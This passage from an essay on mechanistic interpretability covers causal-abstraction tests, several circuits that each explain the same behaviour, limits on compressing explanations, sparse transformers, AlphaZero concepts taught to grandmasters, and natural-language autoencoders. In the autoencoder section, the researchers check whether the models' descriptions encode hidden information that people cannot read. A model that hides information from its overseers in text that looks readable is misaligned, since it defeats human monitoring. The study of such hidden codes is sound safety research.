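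The results for language models were more extreme. In the test, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone, so the model should predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the one that has not just appeared as the giver. Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and non-linear maps reached perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. A model with random weights can't be carrying out this algorithm in any useful sense, so a perfect score is not enough to show that a model uses an algorithm.

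Linear maps gave more believable results. They came close to perfect IIA only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance. But their accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's performance, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task itself.

### Several explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a program to try huge numbers of possible explanations. One of these networks had learned the same task as the small network with inputs a and b, but had two hidden layers of three units each.

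They found 85 circuits that reproduced its outputs perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that each unit in a circuit might be computing, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. One unit can have several interpretations. In the small network, for example, p takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If only 0 counts as "off", p indicates that at least one input is on. If 0 and 1 both count as "off", it indicates that both inputs are on. Only the first reading fits the rest of that network's calculation, but in a larger network many readings can fit.

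Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 maps with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but did not eliminate the ambiguity.

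These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network can store a value twice, as the network with units A and B does, and then each explanation correctly locates one copy. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* groups maps that lead to the same interpretation into one class, which would remove such duplicates but would not resolve cases where the same units fit two different algorithms.

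Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might not have this problem, but later work suggests that they do. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a model's size that many of them add up to nearly the same result, and small differences in that result don't change the model's answer if it scores well above the alternatives.

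Studies disagree about how much the choice of circuit matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that circuits with different structures can implement the same function, in which case the choice between them would matter little. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The number of alternative explanations therefore seems to depend on the behaviour being explained as well as the method.

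One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone with practical aims could accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. This seems reasonable if the competing explanations match on everything the person needs to know, but less so if the bank's network relies on postcodes according to one explanation and not according to another.

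### Crediting the wrong input

The LessWrong forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes how this could happen. Suppose a network has two inputs that are always equal, and its output depends only on the first. A high-level model in which the output depends only on the second can still count as a causal abstraction, because the post's definition covers only inputs that actually occur. If the two inputs ever differed, the high-level model would make wrong predictions. In the bank's case, if every low-income applicant lived in the same few postcodes, an account that attributed decisions to postcodes could qualify even though the network used only income.

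Anyone who can run the network can expose the mistake by changing one input and not the other. But this combination of inputs doesn't normally occur, and researchers often avoid unusual states because the results can be misleading. If they use only realistic values, they can miss the mistake.

A commenter suggested adding a condition to the explanation, in this case that the inputs are equal. The post's author replied that this would make its predictions correct but wouldn't make it a good account of the mechanism. This seems right, because the explanation would still be wrong about the cause.

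Conditions are still useful when a hypothesis holds for some inputs and fails for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a method that groups inputs by whether swaps between them give the predicted results, then trains a classifier to assign new inputs to those groups. A researcher could learn, for example, that a hypothesis with 80% IIA is reliable for short prompts but fails for long ones. The method would not reveal the mistake in the puzzle, though, because every swap between inputs that actually occur succeeds.

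### What justifies a restriction

Too many explanations pass causal tests, so researchers add restrictions. If they add a restriction so that people can follow the result, a human standard already affects which components and algorithms they select. Other restrictions would be equally justified if a program were using the explanation.

| Restriction | Main reason for it | Does it depend on human readers? |
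|---|---|---|
| Keep only the smallest circuit | Simplicity | No |
| Limit the complexity of the map | Simplicity | No, but someone has to set the limit |
| Use only linear maps | A hypothesis about how networks store information | No |
| Require success on new inputs | Generalisation | No, but someone has to choose the inputs |
| Keep about 80% of the influence in a graph | Human convenience | Yes |
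| Test only algorithms that people can understand | Human convenience | Yes |

Limiting the map's complexity would exclude lookup tables, but more complicated maps usually have higher IIA, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Researchers never settled a similar debate about probes, which are small programs trained to read information from a network's activations. One option is to count the map's length as part of the explanation, much as ARC's surprise accounting penalises brute-force lists. This would favour short maps whether the reader was a person or a program.

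Linear maps are easier to work with, but the restriction to them also has a basis in how networks operate. Each layer begins by multiplying and adding activations, so later parts of a network can easily use information stored in a linear form. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly, although other researchers had found non-linear storage in small networks. However, most of the searches they describe assumed linearity and would probably have missed any exceptions.

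Even when researchers use only linear maps, more than one explanation can fit. Suppose the adding network stores a, b and c in separate units and adds all three in one step. A researcher could use a linear map to recover a + b and a − b from the first two units. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the sum is 3 and the difference is −1. If the researcher changes the sum to 9 and keeps the difference the same, the first two units become 4 and 5, and the network outputs 12. The hypothesis that the network first adds a and b would pass every test of this kind, and so would the hypothesis that it first adds b and c, although the network does neither.

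Geiger, Harding and Icard rely more on generalisation. They compare the theorem about unrestricted maps to older arguments by Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that carrying out a computation becomes trivial if the definition is loose enough. They don't conclude that such maps explain nothing, because even a very strange map identifies interventions that control a precisely defined behaviour, if that behaviour is all someone cares about. Identifying such interventions is much of what interventionists want from an explanation.

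People usually want to know what a system will do in situations they have not observed. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. One explanation is that she compares the shapes, compares the faces and then compares the results. If so, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad. They cite similar evidence for language models. Researchers used linear maps to locate variables in a model, and these variables helped predict how the model would handle new versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

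Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. When they trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its IIA was low. The map had captured something about the original names rather than a general procedure for choosing between two people. They agree that generalisation should play a crucial role, but note that their maps did generalise to new examples with familiar names.

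A program could carry out this test, but someone has to decide which new inputs matter. A map that works for new English names may fail for Japanese ones, and whether that failure matters depends on where people will use the model. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that good explanations suit the goals, interests, limitations and background knowledge of their users. A program can also have goals and limitations, in the sense that engineers give it a task and a fixed amount of memory, so this does not require that a person understand the explanation.

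Generalisation also fails to decide between some hypotheses. In the adding network with three separate units, the a + b and b + c hypotheses both work for every possible set of numbers. The practical response to non-uniqueness is most convincing here, because someone who only wants to predict the sum can use either hypothesis and always be right. In the LessWrong puzzle, by contrast, the rival accounts disagree whenever the two inputs differ, so testing more varied inputs can show which is correct.

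Human influence is clearest in the choice of which algorithms to test. Méloux and colleagues point out that there is no systematic method for making this choice, and that researchers have proposed a few algorithms by hand. Researchers naturally propose algorithms they can understand. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* even defines a mechanistic explanation as an algorithm that "we can understand". But the formula for IIA doesn't require the algorithm to be understandable, so a program could propose one with 40,000 variables and score it in the same way.

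Developers can also change the network to fit the explanation. Stanford AI Lab describes interchange intervention training, in which developers choose a high-level model and train the network to match that model's predictions after swaps, as well as to give the right answers on ordinary inputs. A bank could use this to move its network towards a procedure that its staff understand. The procedure would then describe the network better because the network had changed, while the standard for a faithful explanation stayed the same.

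## Whether people can understand what networks compute

If people could already understand whatever a network computes, developers would have less reason to reshape it around a procedure that people can follow. How much people can understand also determines what we lose by requiring explanations to be understandable. If no person could ever grasp a faithful account of some behaviour, the requirement makes that behaviour inexplicable, even to a researcher whose program has found all its causes.

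### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the hopeful view as a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In their account, a person can immediately understand any concepts they share with a network, and may learn others with effort or a good explanation. Any that remain are alien concepts, which the network's computation depends on but nobody can translate into human terms.

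The strong version of the principle holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, and the weak version holds that they can understand most of it. Both versions apply only to systems that contain explanatory knowledge and belong to "some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. Both concern what people can understand with plenty of time, good explanations, and aids to memory and thought.

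They draw an analogy with universal computers, following the physicist David Deutsch. With enough time and memory, a universal computer can simulate any other computer. Perhaps people can similarly understand any other intelligence of the same class. But simulating something is much easier than understanding it. A person could work through the bank's file by hand and still not understand what it computes.

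A single important alien concept would refute the strong version. To refute the weak version, someone would have to show that people cannot understand most of a network's important behaviour, which requires a way to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers in mechanistic interpretability should consider changing direction if the weak version is refuted.

In practice, both versions are hard to refute. Researchers who fail to understand a concept may need more time or better tools. Until someone defines the complexity class, a defender can say that any apparent counterexample falls outside it. Evidence can still make the principle more or less plausible.

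### Networks as complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that researchers can explain a large neural network by tracing its components. They describe neural networks as complex systems, which have huge numbers of parts with many weak connections between them. Such systems have properties that a few of their parts would not have on their own. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule in the air.

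Hendrycks and Hiscott call it "just an assumption" that AI systems reason through specific processes that people can grasp. They compare networks with people. A driver who parks in one space rather than the next often can't say why, because too many small influences contributed to the choice. If people can't fully explain their own decisions, it seems ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a network of similar complexity.

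The weather example supports a narrower conclusion than this. Meteorologists can't follow the molecules, but they can explain a storm by differences in pressure and temperature, which people can understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a similar approach to networks, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons. They point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that researchers can learn less from single components than from how the components are organised. Their objection therefore counts mainly against explanations in terms of small parts, which the Principle of Explanatory Optimism doesn't require.

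The parking example is more of a problem for the principle. If a hundred slight influences happened to add up to one choice, there may be no higher-level pattern to find. It would be true to say that many small things together decided the choice, but that would not help anyone predict where the driver will park tomorrow.

### The compression limit

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person could easily hold in mind might fill less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. The explanation would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the weights. They suggest that if such compression were possible, developers could probably have made the model itself much smaller.

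Counting the possibilities makes the limit more precise. There are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits, so explanations of that length can distinguish at most 2ⁿ networks. If a network has P parameters of b bits each, there are 2^(bP) possible sets of parameters. The share of these that can have an exact explanation of their own is therefore at most

2ⁿ / 2^(bP) = 2^(n − bP).

If n stays fixed while P grows, this share shrinks towards zero. Most large networks would then have to have the same explanation as a vast number of others, so the explanation would leave out whatever distinguishes them.

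However, this calculation covers every possible set of parameters. Most of these sets have no pattern, and training does not choose among them at random. With a million inputs instead of two, the small network would have about two million weights, but the one-line rule for the 20-input version would still describe its outputs exactly. The minimum length of an explanation depends on how much independent information the network uses, which can be far less than its number of parameters suggests.

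Language models use a lot of independent information, such as the capitals of the 50 US states, so a fixed-length account of this information would have to leave out more as a model learned more. But a person can understand how a model looks up a capital without memorising all 50, so leaving out facts doesn't always prevent understanding.

Leaving out exceptions is more serious. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity deals with cases that no simple rule handles correctly, and that dangers often arise in those cases. If a simple rule is wrong about the loan customer, she can ask for an explanation of her own case. A safety researcher has a harder task, because she needs to find the exceptions before they cause harm, and a rule that omits them doesn't help her find them.

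### How often attribution graphs help

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used attribution graphs, which trace how a model produced a piece of output, to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They reported how often the graphs led to an explanation they found useful.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answered "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This explanation is easy to follow, and a reader could have used it to predict the result of the swap. But it is incomplete because it leaves out a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that the model used alongside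 the two steps.

The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in their successful cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

People may still be able to understand the other three-quarters. Some failures probably come from the method, which leaves out, for example, how the model directs its attention. The successes are also uncertain evidence for optimism, because the researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying.

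### Networks trained to have fewer connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make networks easier to understand by forcing most of their weights to be zero during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models on Python code this way, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. This leaves each unit with few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept across many units.

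They tested the models on 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit for this had just 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. One unit responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind.
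2. A second unit is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
3. An attention component uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

Another circuit determined whether the model closed a list with one bracket or two. It averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and predicted two closing brackets if the average was high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average. In a simplified case, two opening brackets in ten pieces of text average 0.2, but two in 100 average only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in ten. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability,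 although the researchers had worked out the weakness from a sparse model.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced models. The researchers also chose the three circuits they studied closely because they looked simple. In early experiments, they linked a sparse model to an ordinary one and used the sparse model's units to change what the ordinary one did. This approach might eventually help people understand models already in use.

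A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models are individually interpretable, far more than in ordinary models. These results suggest that the difficulty of understanding a network depends partly on how developers train it. They are weaker evidence that people can understand the networks developers prefer to build.

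### Explanations that only seem convincing

The prediction about long lists is better evidence of understanding than the researchers' feeling that the circuit made sense. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe several explanations that seemed right but failed when tested.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, and the highlighted parts often look sensible to people. But researchers who replaced layers of a network with random values reported in 2020 that some of these maps barely changed, so those maps can't explain what the network had learned.

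In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model. The sentences seemed to share a clear pattern, but in a different collection of text, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence. Someone who had seen only the first collection would have had a simple and convincing account of the neuron, but would have made bad predictions about the second.

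Van der Waa and colleagues found that even an accurate explanation may not help people predict what a system will do. Gao and colleagues made a successful prediction, but they had found the circuit themselves and studied it for about a day. To show that the explanation conveys understanding, someone would have to give it to other people and compare their predictions with those of people who had seen only examples of the model's behaviour.

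### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for concepts unfamiliar to humans, because people have studied the game for centuries and machines now play it much better than any person. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could accurately detect many human chess concepts in its network.

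Other evidence suggests that strong chess networks go beyond human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations". That doesn't make these representations alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because people may still be able to learn unfamiliar concepts.

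Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could learn such concepts. They represented each concept as a list of numbers that gives a score to any state of the network. They found and filtered the concepts as follows:

1. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered, and looked for a concept whose score distinguished the two.
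2. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind.
3. They checked that the concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, as a sign that it was new to people.

The teaching stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the check for novelty eliminated 27.1% of the rest. The researchers then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same three or four concepts. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move.

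| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

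Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. No comparison group studied other puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers also favoured concepts that a student network could learn, so the results can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

The grandmasters learned to use some chess concepts from AlphaZero, which is different from learning how its network computes them. Even the researchers found it hard to say exactly what two puzzles based on the same concept had in common. A grandmaster might therefore find the right move in a new position but not be able to predict what AlphaZero would play if someone changed part of its network. The study is good evidence that people can learn some unfamiliar machine concepts, but weaker evidence that they can understand a network's mechanisms.

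### New words and plain-language descriptions

The grandmasters learned from puzzles, so they didn't need words for the concepts. Schut and colleagues note that any description in existing words will resemble existing ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. Been Kim, one of those colleagues, and two other researchers argued in 2025 that people cannot understand AI with their existing vocabulary. But a new word is no better than one of Wentworth's random labels until people learn how to use it, which may take examples and practice like the grandmasters' puzzles.

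Researchers at Anthropic have made surprising progress in describing what models compute with existing words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. The first takes an activation, a long list of numbers from one point in the model's computation, and describes it in ordinary language. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close.

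The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The pairs they trained reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well even if people can't read it. In some early experiments, the text became garbled as the score rose, so the second copy could use descriptions that people could not understand. The researchers avoided this by first training the models to write and read ordinary summaries. They then checked for hidden codes by rewording the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

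The descriptions have helped people find the cause of a fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to examine the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

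However, many of the descriptions' specific claims were false. When the model read a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. False claims remained common throughout training. The general themes were more reliable than the details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby words.

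The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured causes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the description to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activation. This succeeded about half the time, often producing lines that ended in "mouse" or "house".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest variance explained as one way to measure how much of a network people can understand. But a program does the reconstructing, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that people understand 80% of an activation, and the missing 20% could include whatever matters most to the model's next step. A description of one activation also leaves out how the network produced it. Even so, the results count against the idea that ordinary language can capture almost nothing of what happens inside a network.

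### What one person can hold in mind

Hendrycks and Hiscott mean an explanation that ideally fits in a person's short-term memory, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow unlimited time and tools. Each pair could be right under its own standard. Perhaps nobody could ever hold a good explanation of a whole language model in mind at once, but many people working together could understand most of the model in pieces.

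The sparse circuits allow a very rough estimate of the work involved. If one researcher can understand a dozen nodes in a day, the bank's 40,000 units would take that person about 3,300 days. That is far too long for a loan decision, but a team of 150 could finish in about a month of working days.

This estimate assumes that the work grows in proportion to the number of units. But 40,000 units form about 800 million pairs, and if most pairs interacted in their own way, even a large team would struggle to divide up the work. If instead the units formed groups that affected one another only through a few totals, some people could each study one group while others studied how the totals combine. How a network is organised may therefore matter more than its size.

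Even in sparse networks, it is not always easy to separate a circuit from the rest of the network. The four main components of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The components involved in counting brackets have 1,500, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace that circuit without knowing the task in advance. They expect complex behaviour in more capable models to involve extremely large circuits, which people may need help from AI systems to understand.

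None of the failures so far shows that a network is beyond human understanding in principle. Showing that would require ruling out every accurate account that people could learn in parts, including accounts that use concepts nobody has thought of yet. People came to understand Newton's theory of gravitation over time, and the grandmasters seem to have learned moves that at first struck them as unnatural. But each time, people had only a few new ideas to learn. A network might depend on thousands of unfamiliar concepts at once, and Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

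For someone who has to make a decision about a network now, it makes little difference whether an explanation is unavailable temporarily or permanently. If researchers would need 30 years to explain why a bank refused a customer a loan, the customer could not use their explanation to contest the decision.
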